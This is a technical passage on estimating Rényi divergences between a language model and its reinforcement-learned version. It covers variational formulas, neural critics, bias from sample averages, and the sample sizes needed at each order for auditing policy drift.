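The log density ratio, g* = ln(π/π_ref), attains the supremum. With this critic, both expectations equal S = E_π w^(α−1) = E_ref w^α. The formula then gives (α/(α−1)) ln S − ln S = (1/(α−1)) ln S, which is D_α.

Adding a constant c to every score leaves the bound unchanged, because both terms grow by αc and the increases cancel. A critic therefore only has to match the log ratio up to a constant to be optimal. For example, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β has log ratio r/β − ln Z, so on a single prompt the reward divided by β is an optimal critic, and Z doesn't need to be calculated. Across many prompts, this critic is no longer exactly optimal, because Z varies with the prompt and the constant has to be the same for all of them.

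More generally, if the log ratio is a weighted sum of k known features plus a constant, we can search over k weights instead of all functions. Birrell and colleagues point out this simplification for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal.

In the list example, only the gap between the two scores matters. The optimal gap is ln 5 − ln 0.556 = ln 9, or 2.197. At order 2, the critic with scores 0 and 1 gives

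2 ln(0.5 + 0.5e) − ln(0.9 + 0.1e²) = 1.240 − 0.494 = 0.746

and the optimal critic gives 2 × 1.022 − 1.022 = 1.022, the true D_2. The table shows the effect of other gaps.

| Score for "list" minus score for "no list" | Order ½ | Order 1 (KL) | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.241 | −0.435 | −0.669 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.341 | 0.746 |
| 2.197 (optimal) | 0.223 | 0.511 | 1.022 |
| 5 | −0.136 | −0.256 | 0.929 |
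| Growing without limit | −∞ | −∞ | 0.916 |

A critic that scores in the wrong direction gives a negative value, which is a valid but useless lower bound. The optimal critic is the same at every order, so a good critic can give lower bounds at several orders. However, an imperfect critic can do well at one order and badly at another. With a gap of 5, the bound in the table is close to the true divergence at order 2 but uninformative at order ½ and for KL.

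The shortfall has an exact expression, as it does for KL. Let P_α be the distribution proportional to π^α π_ref^(1−α), and let q be proportional to π_ref e^(αg). If D_α is finite, rearranging the formula gives

D_α(π‖π_ref) − (value of the critic g) = D_(1/α)(P_α‖q)

In the example at order 2, P_2 gives lists a probability of 90%, while the critic with scores 0 and 1 gives them 45% under q. The divergence of order ½ between these two distributions is about 0.28 nats, the difference between 1.022 and 0.746. As the order rises, P_α concentrates on the outputs with the largest density ratios, so the critic's accuracy on those outputs matters more.

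Sometimes no critic attains the supremum. Suppose a developer keeps only the reference responses that pass a filter, and one in twenty passes. The log ratio of every rejected response is then −∞, but critics with finite scores can still come arbitrarily close to the supremum. At order 2, scoring rejected responses 2 below accepted ones gives 2.70 nats, and scoring them 5 below gives 2.995, while the true value is ln 20 = 2.996. Birrell and colleagues prove that, in general, allowing only bounded critics does not lower the supremum. Their result also covers infinite divergences, which occur at orders above 1 when the fine-tuned policy can produce outputs that the reference cannot. Critics can then raise the value without limit by scoring those outputs ever higher.

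### Simple critics and the earlier bounds

A critic can also be restricted on purpose so that its score depends only on a feature of the output, such as its length or a classifier's label. The highest lower bound it can then give is the divergence between the two models' distributions of that feature. By the data-processing inequality, this is at most the divergence between their full output distributions.

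With a yes-or-no label for a behaviour A, the best critic gives the yes-or-no inequality used earlier to cap rare behaviours. Atar and colleagues consider a more extreme critic, which scores 0 on A and −M everywhere else, with M growing without limit. For orders above 1 the formula then gives

(α/(α−1)) ln π(A) − ln π_ref(A) ≤ D_α

This rearranges the Hölder cap on rare behaviours. For lists at order 2, it gives 2 ln 0.5 − ln 0.1 = 0.916, the last entry in the table. The extreme critic gives −∞ for KL, so the Hölder formula provides no cap at order 1.

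Counting how often a behaviour appears under each policy is equivalent to using a critic with two scores. A more detailed critic can raise the lower bound by capturing differences between the policies that the count misses.

### The older formula with a third distribution

An earlier variational formula describes the Rényi divergence through KL divergences to a third distribution, R. For α above 1 it is

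D_α(π‖π_ref) = sup_R { KL(R‖π_ref) − (α/(α−1)) KL(R‖π) }

For α between 0 and 1, the expression is the same but the supremum becomes an infimum, the largest number that the expression never goes below for any R. Shayevitz proved this for finite sets of outcomes in *A Note on a Characterization of Rényi Measures* (2010). Anantharam proved it for general distributions, and also for negative orders, in *A Variational Characterization of Rényi Divergences* (2017). Van Erven and Harremoës trace the central identity in the proof to earlier work by Imre Csiszár.

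Above order 1, a good R is far from the reference but still close to the fine-tuned policy. The best R is P_α, whenever KL(P_α‖π) is finite. In the list example, P_2 puts probability 0.9 on lists. Its KL divergence is 1.758 nats from the reference and 0.368 nats from the fine-tuned policy, so the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 1.758 − 2 × 0.368 = 1.022 nats.

The formula is useful for theory. For example, choosing R = π makes the second term zero and leaves KL(π‖π_ref), so D_α is at least the KL divergence for orders above 1 and at most the KL divergence for orders between 0 and 1.

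But the formula is hard to use with samples alone, because its expectations are under R, and nobody has samples from the best R, which depends on the unknown probabilities. Even with samples from a suitable R, computing KL(R‖π) directly would require the probability of each sample under both R and π. We could instead estimate each KL divergence with its own critic, but the result would no longer be a guaranteed bound. Above order 1, the formula subtracts one KL divergence from another, and subtracting a number that is too low can make the result too high. Between 0 and 1, every R gives an upper bound on D_α if the KL divergences are exact, but if we replace them with lower bounds, the result could be above or below D_α.

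Mroueh proves that the two formulas are dual to each other. For α above 1, the newer one follows from the older one in a few lines. Write c for α/(α−1) and replace KL(R‖π_ref) with its Donsker-Varadhan formula, using f for the critic:

D_α = sup_R sup_f { E_R f − ln E_ref e^f − c KL(R‖π) }

The order of two suprema doesn't matter, so we can maximise over R first. The best R is the fine-tuned policy tilted by f/c, and the largest value of E_R f − c KL(R‖π) is c ln E_π e^(f/c). This leaves

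D_α = sup_f { c ln E_π e^(f/c) − ln E_ref e^f }

Setting f = αg gives the formula of Birrell and colleagues. It no longer contains R, and its expectations are under the two policies, which we can sample. This is Toland duality, which applies to differences of convex functions. For α between 0 and 1, the older formula minimises over R and maximises over the critic, so exchanging the minimum and maximum needs a separate convexity argument.

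### A version without the second logarithm

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularized Rényi Divergences*, derive another formula that still needs only samples from the two policies. Rescaled to the present normalisation, it is

D_α(π‖π_ref) = sup_u { (α/(α−1)) ln E_π u^((α−1)/α) − E_ref u } + 1

where u is any positive function. It follows from setting u = e^(αg) and using the fact that ln z is at most z − 1. The reference term is now a plain average, and the network can output u directly, with no exponential to magnify its errors. The paper reports that this form behaves better in estimation than the original, particularly above order 1.

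The variational formula also extends to order ∞, where the first term becomes ln E_π u. The definition of D_∞ involves the largest density ratio, but the formula still requires only averages of u.

In this version, however, the bound depends on the scale of u. For the critic with scores 0 and 1 at order 2, u is 1 for "no list" and e² for "list", which gives 0.601 nats, less than the 0.746 from the original formula. Dividing u by its average under the reference, 1.639, restores the 0.746. The critic therefore has to learn a normalising constant that cancels in the original formula.

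### Exact expectations and sample averages

All these lower bounds hold for exact expectations. Once sample averages replace them, the result can exceed the true divergence.

Suppose we collect ten outputs from each policy in the list example. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten reference outputs contains a list. If that happens and five of the ten fine-tuned outputs contain lists, the critic with scores 0 and 1 gives 2 ln(0.5 + 0.5e) − ln 1 = 1.240 nats at order 2. This exceeds the true D_2 of 1.022, even though the critic was not trained on the data. If we now adjust the scores to maximise the sample value, we can raise the score for lists indefinitely, and the estimate grows without limit because the reference sample has no lists to offset the increase. A gap of 5 between the scores gives 8.6 nats.

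Averaging the result over many repeated samples would not remove the error entirely, because the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality. The formula subtracts the reference term, so its bias raises the estimate. Above order 1, the bias in the fine-tuned policy's term lowers the estimate. Between orders 0 and 1, that term has a negative coefficient, so its bias also raises the estimate.

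Birrell and colleagues identify two approximations in a neural-network estimate. The network can represent only some critics, and samples stand in for the policies. With exact expectations, a limited network can only lower the estimate, but sampling can raise or lower it. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the estimate converges to the true divergence as the sample grows and the network becomes more flexible, but a particular estimate can still exceed the true value.

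Fixing the critic before drawing fresh outputs prevents it from fitting chance patterns in those outputs. The estimate can still be too high, as it was in the example, where the critic with scores 0 and 1 was fixed in advance. A lower confidence bound therefore also has to account for the sampling error in both averages.

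## Training a critic on model outputs

No one appears to have published a neural estimate of the Rényi divergence between a language model and its reinforcement-learned version, so the procedure below combines the variational formula with practices from neighbouring fields. The closest published method is a privacy audit in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Kim, Varshney and Alabi, 2026). The audit trains many models with and without one extra example, records each model's loss on that example, and uses a neural critic to estimate the Rényi divergence between the two distributions of losses. That critic takes a single number as input, whereas a critic for policy drift has to score a prompt and a whole response.

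### From prompts to a reported value

These steps estimate D_α for any positive order except 1. For KL, the first term of V becomes the plain average of g.

```
Inputs: policies π and π_ref, order α, score limit M, batch size b

1. Draw N prompts at random from a fixed prompt distribution.
2. For each prompt x, sample a response y from π and a response z
   from π_ref under the same decoding settings.
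3. Assign each prompt, with both of its responses, to the
   training, validation or test set.
4. Turn each prompt-response pair into a vector e(x, y) with a
   frozen embedding model.
5. Define the critic g(x, y) = M tanh(h(e(x, y)) / M),
   where h is a small neural network.
6. For any set S of prompts, define
   V(g; S) = α/(α−1) · ln[ mean over S of exp((α−1) g(x, y)) ]
             − ln[ mean over S of exp(α g(x, z)) ]
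7. Repeat until V(g; validation) stops rising:
      draw b prompts from the training set
      adjust h to increase V(g; batch)
8. Keep the version of g with the highest validation value.
9. Compute V(g; test) once and report it.
```

The choice of prompts changes the quantity being estimated as well as the precision of the estimate. In the earlier case, a model drifts by 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the others. If an auditor oversamples the prompts where it drifts until they make up half of the set, KL rises from 0.10 to 5.0 nats and D_2 from 5.40 to 9.31. Oversampling is a sensible way to look for drift, but the result applies only to the new mix of prompts.

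Both policies should answer the same prompts. If each had its own set, one set might by chance contain more coding questions, and that difference could register as drift. A critic whose score depends only on the prompt gives a divergence estimate of at most zero on any sample when the prompts are shared.

The two models have to use the same decoding settings, so that a difference in settings isn't measured as drift. If those settings discard unlikely tokens, the true divergence can be infinite, but a critic bounded by M would still give a finite estimate that depends on M.

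### Why the data need three parts

A large enough critic can memorise its training data. Suppose the two policies are identical, so the true divergence is zero, and M is 5. The critic can give +5 to every training response from one policy and −5 to every one from the other. The training value is then 2αM, or 20 nats at order 2. If the same critic gives fresh responses +5 or −5 with equal probability, its exact value is −0.69 nats.

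Splitting by prompt matters because responses to the same prompt are often nearly the same. If one went into the training set and another into the test set, the critic's test score would partly reflect memorisation.

The validation set shows when memorisation begins, but the highest of many validation values is partly luck, so it also tends to be too high. The test set avoids this bias because nobody uses it to choose anything. Each prompt in the validation or test set leaves one fewer for training, but a small test set is risky above order 1, since the result may depend on a few rare responses that it would miss.

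### Choosing a representation of the text

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands. By the data-processing inequality, the Rényi divergence between the two models' outputs after a fixed embedding is no larger than the divergence between the original texts.

A small critic can use only the differences between texts that their embedding vectors make easy to find, even if every text has its own vector and so no information is lost in principle. An embedding model that groups texts by topic may produce almost the same vector for a working program and a copy with one unsafe line. If the embedding model processes only the first 512 tokens, the critic can't detect any drift after that point.

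Training a full language model as the critic could find more of these differences, but its far larger number of weights makes it easier to memorise the data, and each training step takes much more computation than a step on stored vectors. An improvement that takes less computation is to add features such as the response's length, a classifier's labels or, if the auditor has it, the proxy reward. The reward is a particularly good candidate because, for the best policy under a KL penalty, it determines the log density ratio up to a constant for each prompt. An auditor can try several representations and choose between them on the validation set.

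### The score limit and the batch size

The limit M stops a few responses from driving the value up indefinitely, as happened earlier when a sample of ten reference outputs contained no lists, but it also keeps very large density ratios from counting in full. For the earlier example of a policy that emits one extreme string 1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference, D_2 is about 1,330 nats. With M = 5, no critic can give more than 10.8, which is enough to reveal a serious change but not its size.

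Small batches cause a different error, because the logarithm of a sample average is biased. In the bulleted-list example, the optimal critic at order 2 has an exact value of 1.02 nats. The average batch value is 1.52 nats with ten outputs from each policy per batch, and 1.025 with 1,000 from each.

This bias also affects what the critic learns. In the same example, batches that contain no list from the reference can only raise the score for lists. Even if training started from the optimal critic, the average step would make the score for lists too high.

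Kim and colleagues reduce the problem with a technique from an earlier neural estimator of KL. They keep a running average of the exponential terms over many batches and use it to correct the gradient. They also use only orders between 1 and 2, because earlier estimators of this kind had large errors at higher orders. For language-model outputs, storing the embeddings also helps, because a small critic can then process thousands of responses per step.

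The auditor can instead train a classifier to tell the two policies' outputs apart, like the discriminator of Laidlaw and colleagues, and use its log odds as g. The classifier's loss is a plain average over outputs, so small batches do not bias its gradient. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, train their critics this way. The auditor then needs V only for the validation and test sets.

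### Tests with a known answer

Birrell and colleagues tested their estimator on problems where they could calculate the true divergence. In the best-known one, they drew samples from two four-dimensional normal distributions and passed them through a nonlinear map into 5,000 dimensions. The map was one-to-one, so it left the divergence unchanged. They trained a critic with one hidden layer of 128 units directly on the 5,000-dimensional data, in batches of 1,000.

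At orders 0.2 and 0.3, the estimates settled slightly above the true value. At order 0.9 and for KL, training failed to converge. Birrell and colleagues describe orders above 1 as harder still.

This failure is worrying because the two distributions are not very far apart. Their KL divergence is about 2.2 nats in one direction and 1.5 in the other, while the GPT-2 model of film reviews had drifted by 6.76. However, part of the difficulty above order 1 comes from the problem itself, because the true divergence is infinite from order 2 upwards if the distribution with the shifted mean comes first.

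Birrell and colleagues also varied the number of samples, N, and found that the relative error fell approximately as N^(−1.4), with little dependence on the order. At that rate, about five times as much data reduces the error tenfold. Ordinary sampling noise falls as N^(−0.5), so the same improvement would take 100 times as much data. The faster rate probably reflects less memorisation as N grew, since every run took 10,000 training steps regardless of dataset size. The rate is unlikely to continue indefinitely, and it gives no information about orders at which training does not converge.

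Two other tests had no simple hidden structure. For pairs of correlated 20-dimensional normal variables, the estimator was accurate at order ½ over a wide range of correlations. For products of 25 beta distributions, a network with only four hidden units did poorly and in several cases did not converge. The log density ratio in that problem is a weighted sum of known features, and searching over the weights alone was highly accurate with about as many parameters as the network. This supports giving the critic useful features when the auditor knows of any.

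Like embedded text, these problems have many dimensions, of which only a few may matter. They are easier in other respects, because the first four of the 5,000 coordinates were the hidden variables and the log density ratio was a quadratic function of them. The distributions were also smooth, so the critic could learn about a region from samples near it. Fine-tuning can change text much more abruptly, such as by adding a particular phrase to one response in a thousand. The method's success at low orders is therefore encouraging but doesn't establish that it works for language models, and its failure near order 1 is a clear warning that it may fail there on text too.

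### Repairs that keep the same target

Removing the second logarithm from the formula leaves its maximum at D_α. In their later paper on regularised divergences, Birrell and colleagues compared the two versions on pairs of 1,000-dimensional normal distributions with equal variance. Over 50 runs, the version without the second logarithm had lower variance and mean squared error, and the difference became very large at high orders and when the means were far apart. The same happened in one dimension, so high dimensionality is not the only source of the original formula's instability.

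The new version requires the network to output a positive number, u. Setting u to the absolute value of the last layer's output, x, caused a substantial share of runs to fail with numerical errors. Setting u to 1/(1−x) for negative x and 1+x otherwise solved the problem.

A variance penalty also leaves the target unchanged, provided the auditor uses it only in training. The auditor estimates the sampling variance of the two terms in V and subtracts a multiple of it from the training objective. This favours critics with less extreme scores, which give less noisy estimates but may have looser exact lower bounds.

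That trade can be worthwhile. In the list example at order 2, the optimal critic has an exact value of 1.02 nats, and the critic with scores 0 and 1 has an exact value of 0.75. With 100 outputs from each policy, the standard deviations of their estimates are about 0.31 and 0.15. Subtracting two standard deviations from each exact value leaves 0.40 for the optimal critic and 0.45 for the cruder one.

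### Repairs that change the target

Song and Ermon reduce variance by clipping e^g to between e^(−τ) and e^τ in the reference average of the KL formula, for a τ the user chooses. In a test with correlated normal variables, their estimator's variance was nearly a hundred times smaller than that of an unclipped estimator with similar bias.

However, if only the reference term is clipped, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, and Song and Ermon put "lower-bound" in quotation marks in the method's name. In the list example, if g is the true log density ratio and τ is 1, this clipping shrinks the reference's average and raises the estimate to 0.77 nats, above the true KL of 0.511. Applying the same limits to g in both terms, as the procedure above does with its bounded critic, gives a valid lower bound of 0.47.

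Lee and Shin (2022), in *RényiCL*, wanted to learn image representations with a Rényi objective, but found the plain formula too noisy even on a simple synthetic problem, so they replaced the second distribution with a mixture of both. To measure policy drift this way, we would compare the fine-tuned policy with a pool in which, say, 10% of outputs come from the fine-tuned policy and 90% from the reference. No output can then be more than ten times as common under the fine-tuned policy as in the pool, so the divergence is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, at every order.

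The result is still a lower bound on D_α when the averages are exact, but it can be very loose. In the list example, the mixture lowers D_2 from 1.02 to 0.73 nats. For the policy with the extreme string, it lowers D_2 from about 1,330 nats to 0.08. The mixture therefore removes the signal that makes high orders useful for finding rare behaviours.

Function-space regularisation, from the later paper by Birrell and colleagues, restricts how quickly u can change between nearby points. In the normalisation used here, the regularised divergence is

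D_α^Γ(π‖π_ref) = inf_η { D_α(π‖η) + W_Γ(π_ref, η) }

Here η is any distribution between the two policies, Γ is the set of allowed functions, and W_Γ measures the distance from the reference to η. If Γ consists of the functions whose slope never exceeds 1, W_Γ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The regularised divergence never exceeds the true divergence D_α(π‖π_ref), because choosing η = π_ref leaves only that term. It also stays finite when D_α is infinite, because choosing η = π leaves only the Wasserstein distance.

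Suppose the reference gives response A 1% of the time and response B otherwise, while the fine-tuned policy always gives A. The true divergence is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, at every order. If the embeddings of A and B are 0.5 apart, the regularised divergence is only 0.50. It rises to 3.20 if they are 10 apart and 4.61 if they are 100 apart. A change to a response with similar wording but the opposite meaning could therefore look small. Doubling every embedding would also change the result. A regularised value above the drift limit would show that the true divergence exceeds the limit too, but a lower value would be little evidence that the true divergence is within it.

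Birrell and colleagues tested whether the regularised divergence could detect rare cells. They compared samples of healthy bone marrow cells with samples that also contained a small share of leukaemia cells, using 16 protein measurements per cell. The table gives the probability that a comparison with leukaemia cells produced a higher divergence than a comparison between two healthy samples. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

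| Measure | 0.1% diseased, 100,000 cells | 0.5% diseased, 100,000 cells | 1% diseased, 100,000 cells | 1% diseased, 20,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Order 5 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Order 10 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Order ∞ | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Order ∞ detected diseased cells much better than the other orders once they made up 0.5% of the sample, which suggests that this kind of estimate might also help detect a rare new behaviour in a language model. But order 10 did worse than order 2 at both 0.5% and 1%, so raising the order did not steadily improve detection. The test also does not show whether the estimated divergences were accurate.

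### Rényi objectives with language models

Researchers already use Rényi divergences to train generative models. *ReCAST* (2026) estimates one at each step of a diffusion model's generation to determine which steps to credit for the reward. The established estimators of drift in language models, such as the one by Amini and colleagues, use output probabilities to estimate KL divergence.

The variational formula itself appears in work by Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, a method for self-play. In self-play, a language model trains to distinguish human-written responses from those of its own previous version. The *IRIS* loss is the formula of Birrell and colleagues with its sign reversed. Human responses take the place of the fine-tuned policy's outputs, and the previous version's responses take the place of the reference's. The critic is not a separate network but the log ratio between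 the probabilities that the new and previous versions give to a response:

r(x, y) = ln p_new(y|x) − ln p_previous(y|x)

When the new model version is the best possible, the loss equals −D_α/α, where D_α is the divergence of the human responses from the previous model version's responses. *IRIS* therefore involves a distance from human text and does not measure drift from a reference policy. It also needs output probabilities to compute r.

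Experiments by Liao and colleagues give weak, indirect evidence that a divergence of order 2 is harder to estimate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for five rounds and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks. With the order fixed at 2, the average rose from 41.6% after the first round to 42.9% after the third, then fell to 42.2%. At order ½ it rose in every round, but only to 41.7%. The best result, 44.6%, came from adjusting the order to the estimated gap between the model and the human text. The evidence is weak because benchmark scores depend on much more than the noise in the objective.

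The same kind of critic could measure drift when an auditor can run the reference but receives only text from the fine-tuned policy. The auditor would train a copy of the reference to imitate that text and use ln p_copy − ln π_ref as the critic. For KL, the reference term would then be exactly zero, because the average of p_copy/π_ref under the reference is 1. That leaves

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_π [ ln p_copy(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) ]

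The shortfall is KL(π‖p_copy), so the bound tightens as the copy better matches the fine-tuned policy. The auditor would still have to evaluate the bound on responses held out from the copy's training, but would no longer need samples from the reference. At other orders, the reference term does not vanish, and the auditor would still have to estimate it from samples.

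## How many samples each order needs

Even with a perfect critic, an estimate at order 2 can need billions of times as many outputs as one at order ½. The variational formula averages exponentials of the critic's scores, and a few rare outputs can make up most of the average. A sample that misses those outputs gives the wrong value, no matter how many others it contains.

### Which outputs dominate the averages

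Physicists met this problem when estimating free energy, which they can calculate by averaging an exponential of the work done in repeated runs of an experiment. In *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values*, Jarzynski distinguishes typical runs, which we usually see, from dominant runs, which contribute most to the average. In his example, a piston moves away from a gas so fast that it typically touches almost no particles. In the dominant runs, about half of the particles happen to start fast enough to catch it. These runs look like a reversed film of the piston pushing into the gas. Jarzynski shows that, in general, the dominant runs of a process are time-reversed copies of the typical runs of the opposite process.

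The variational formula behaves similarly. With the optimal critic, g = ln w, the reference term averages w^α over the reference's outputs. Each output contributes in proportion to π_ref w^α, which equals π^α π_ref^(1−α), so typical outputs of P_α, the distribution proportional to that product, dominate the average. They also dominate the fine-tuned policy's term, which averages w^(α−1). For KL, P_1 is the fine-tuned policy, so the reference samples have to include, by chance, outputs typical of that policy. At order 2, P_2 is further from the reference than the fine-tuned policy is.

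To turn this into a sample size, take any positive quantity X and let F = E[X²]/(E[X])². An average of n independent values of X has a relative variance (its variance divided by its squared mean) of (F − 1)/n. For the two terms of the formula,

F_ref = E_ref w^(2α) / (E_ref w^α)² = exp(D_2(P_α‖π_ref))

F_π = E_π w^(2α−2) / (E_π w^(α−1))² = exp(D_2(P_α‖π))

Taking logarithms turns a relative error in an average into an absolute error in nats. With n outputs from the fine-tuned policy and m from the reference, both large, the variance of the estimate is therefore about

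(α/(α−1))² (F_π − 1)/n + (F_ref − 1)/m

In the bulleted-list example, both factors are 1.25 at order ½. At order 2, F_ref is 8.1 and F_π is 1.6. These factors are small because no response became more than five times as likely.

### When the log ratios are normally distributed

The log ratio of a long response is a sum over many tokens, so a normal distribution is a natural first model. Since w must average 1 under the reference, the KL divergence d then fixes everything else. The log ratio has variance 2d under both policies, with mean −d under the reference and d under the fine-tuned policy. For a normal variable with variance 2d, the exponential e^(t ln w) has F = exp(2t²d). Setting t to α and then to α − 1 gives

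F_ref = exp(2α²d)

F_π = exp(2(α−1)²d)

*Free-energy estimates from nonequilibrium trajectories under varying-temperature protocols* (2023) does a similar calculation for normally distributed work. The number of runs needed to reach the dominant values grows exponentially with the variance of the exponent. Here the corresponding number of samples is about exp(α²d), the square root of F_ref, so doubling the order α quadruples α²d.

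The table shows the case d = 4. The third column gives the fraction of reference outputs, those with the highest ratios, that contributes half of the reference average.

| Order | D_α (nats) | Reference outputs supplying half the average | F_ref | F_π | Outputs from each policy for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1 | 24% | 1.6 | 90 | 1,100 |
| ½ | 2 | 7.9% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 320 |
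| 1 (KL) | 4 | 0.23% | 3,000 | 1 | 19,000 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 in 91,000 | 7 × 10⁷ | 7.4 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 8 | 1 in 130 million | 8 × 10¹³ | 3,000 | 1 × 10¹⁴ |

(For KL, the fine-tuned policy's term is a plain average of ln w, with variance 8. The last column is a large-sample approximation and is rough at the higher orders.)

The two factors are equal at order ½ because P_½ lies midway between the policies. For any two policies that can produce the same outputs, not just those in the normal model, both factors equal exp(D_½), which is finite whenever D_½ is. At order 2, F_ref equals exp(3D_4 − 2D_2), so the variance can be infinite even if D_2 is finite.

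With too few samples, the estimate at order 2 is usually too high. Suppose the true D_2 is 8 nats, and an auditor has the optimal critic and 1,000 outputs from each policy. Half of the true reference average comes from outputs so rare that the reference sample has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing any of them. The sample average is therefore far too low, and since the formula subtracts its logarithm, the estimate typically exceeds the true D_2 by more than 3 nats.

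The GPT-2 model of film reviews allows a rough check of the normal model. Its k1 estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 over 512 prompts, which implies about 3.6 for a single response, close to the normal model's prediction of √(2 × 6.76), or 3.7. This supports the normal model for typical responses but not for the rare ones that dominate the averages. If the normal model held for those too, F_ref would be 29 at order ½, about 740,000 for KL and 3 × 10²³ at order 2.

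Most of these samples are needed because the estimator works without output probabilities. With those probabilities, one can average w^(α−1) over the fine-tuned policy's outputs and skip the reference term. At d = 4, about 4,700 outputs are then enough to estimate D_2 with a standard error of 10%, and 50 are enough for KL.

### Less extreme critics and easier kinds of drift

An auditor who accepts a looser bound can use far fewer samples. If we multiply the optimal critic's scores by a number c between 0 and 1, the exact lower bound in the normal model becomes (2c − c²)D_α, and F_ref falls to exp(2α²c²d). With c = ½, the bound is three quarters of the divergence. At order 2 and d = 4, that is 6 nats instead of 8, but F_ref drops from 8 × 10¹³ to 3,000, and about 8,000 outputs from each policy give a standard error of 10%. The bound is still well above the KL divergence of 4 nats. A trained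 critic will not be an exact multiple of the log ratio, but an auditor can still try several values of c on the validation set.

High orders are also much easier to estimate when no ratio is far above the rest. If a developer keeps only the one response in twenty that passes a filter, F_ref is 20 at every order. For best-of-16 without ties, F_ref is 16 at order 2, whereas a normal log ratio with the same KL of 1.84 nats would make it 2.5 million. But an auditor who has only samples doesn't know in advance which kind of drift has occurred.

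### Evidence from neural estimators

For KL, Song and Ermon prove that when the critic is the true density ratio, the variance of the reference average over n outputs is at least (e^KL − 1)/n. This follows because the variance is exactly (e^(D_2) − 1)/n and D_2 is at least the KL divergence. They conclude that the batch size has to grow like e^KL to keep the variance steady. In the normal model, D_2 is twice the KL divergence, so the batch size has to grow like e^(2KL).

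One experiment tested this on the mutual information between two correlated 20-dimensional normal variables, which is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if independent. With batches of 64, an estimator without the logarithm had a variance of 0.06 at 2 nats, 1.36 at 6 nats and 99 at 10 nats. An estimator that kept the logarithm and trained its critic as a classifier had a variance of only 1.5 at 10 nats, with a bias of 0.2. Cubing one variable leaves the mutual information unchanged, but it raised the second estimator's bias to 2.8. That estimator's accuracy therefore depended on how the data were represented, which is also a concern for text embeddings.

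Wunder, Groß and colleagues (2021) extend the variance bound to imperfect critics in *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation*. For a critic g, the KL divergence in the exponent becomes KL(q_g ‖ q), where q is the reference and q_g is the reference reweighted by e^g. The minimum noise therefore depends on the drift implied by the critic's scores, so shrinking the scores lowers this minimum.

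The privacy audit by Kim and colleagues gives some evidence for orders above 1. They collected 500 losses with the extra example and 500 without it, and chose the training noise so that the divergence followed the normal model. At their weakest privacy setting, d is 5, so the target is 6.25 nats at order 1.25 and 10 nats at order 2. On two image datasets, the estimates were 3.9 and 4.6 nats at order 1.25 but only 2.7 and 2.8 nats at order 2.

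The targets are upper limits, so the estimates may fall short partly because the true divergence is below the target. But the true divergence can't fall as the order rises, so the estimates at the two orders can't both be right. Most likely, 500 losses were too few to estimate the divergence at order 2. At the strongest privacy setting, where the order-2 target was 0.25 nats, the estimates were 0.20 and 0.21.

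An older auditing method did better at the 10-nat target, reaching 5.3 and 6.6 nats. Converting its results to Rényi divergence requires assuming the normal model, so the method doesn't have to observe the rare outputs directly. That assumption is reasonable when the auditor knows the noise is normal, but much less so for a fine-tuned language model.

### Guaranteed sample sizes

Birrell and colleagues give a number of samples that is always enough. Suppose the critic has p weights with a combined size (Euclidean norm) of at most K, its scores lie between −M and M, and L limits how fast they change with the weights. Then the estimate is within ε of the network's best exact value, with probability at least 1 − γ, if

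n ≥ (32C²/ε²) × [ p ln(16LK√p/ε) + 2pM max(α, |α−1|) + ln(4/γ) ]

where

C = max( e^(2αM)/α, e^(2|α−1|M)/|α−1| )

For a critic with M = 5, the leading factor 32C²/ε² is 2.8 million/ε² at order ½ and 1.9 × 10¹⁸/ε² at order 2. Here ε is the error in R_α, so an error of 0.1 nats in D_α corresponds to ε = 0.2 at order ½ and 0.05 at order 2, which makes the leading factors 70 million and 8 × 10²⁰.

The bracket multiplies these numbers by at least the number of weights. With 100,000 weights, even order ½ would need more than 3 × 10¹³ outputs. But Birrell and colleagues got accurate results at order ½ with at most 10 million draws per training run. The condition is so strict because it has to cover every pair of distributions and every critic in the class, and it bounds the exponentials using only the score limit.

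Lowering M to 1 cuts the leading factor at order 2 to 24,000/ε², but then no critic can give a value above 4 nats. Fixing the critic before drawing the test outputs removes the terms that depend on the number of weights, but the exponentials of M remain.

Kim and colleagues prove a similar guarantee, with a constant that also grows like e^(2αM). They call it optimal because they show that, in the worst case, any method needs at least about p/ε² samples to estimate the values of all critics in a class to within ε. But the scores in their worst case lie between −1 and 1, so it doesn't show that the constant must grow exponentially with M.

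### Bounding the distance from the true divergence

Both of these guarantees compare the estimate with the best value that the chosen network can reach, which may be far below D_α. The deviation inequality of Sreekumar and Kato compares it with D_α itself, but needs stronger conditions:

- Neither policy makes any output more than B times as likely as the other does.
- The critics' scores lie between −ln B and ln B.
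- The critic class is simple enough: the logarithm of the number of critics needed to approximate all of them to within a distance r grows more slowly than 1/r².
- Some critic in the class is within δ of the true log ratio on every possible output.

Networks of fixed size with bounded weights and a continuous activation function can meet the condition on simplicity when the inputs lie in a bounded region. The theorem then states that the error is less than

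(B^(2α) + B^(2|α−1|))δ + c v (n^(−1/2) + z)

except with probability at most 2 exp(−min(nz², nz)), for any positive z. Here c depends on the network class, and v grows like B^(2α) + αB^(2|α−1|)/|α−1|, apart from powers of ln B.

If B is e⁵ (about 148), the first term is 297δ at order ½ and 4.9 × 10⁸ δ at order 2. To keep that term below 0.1 nats, the critic would have to match the log ratio everywhere to within 0.0003 at order ½ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at order 2.

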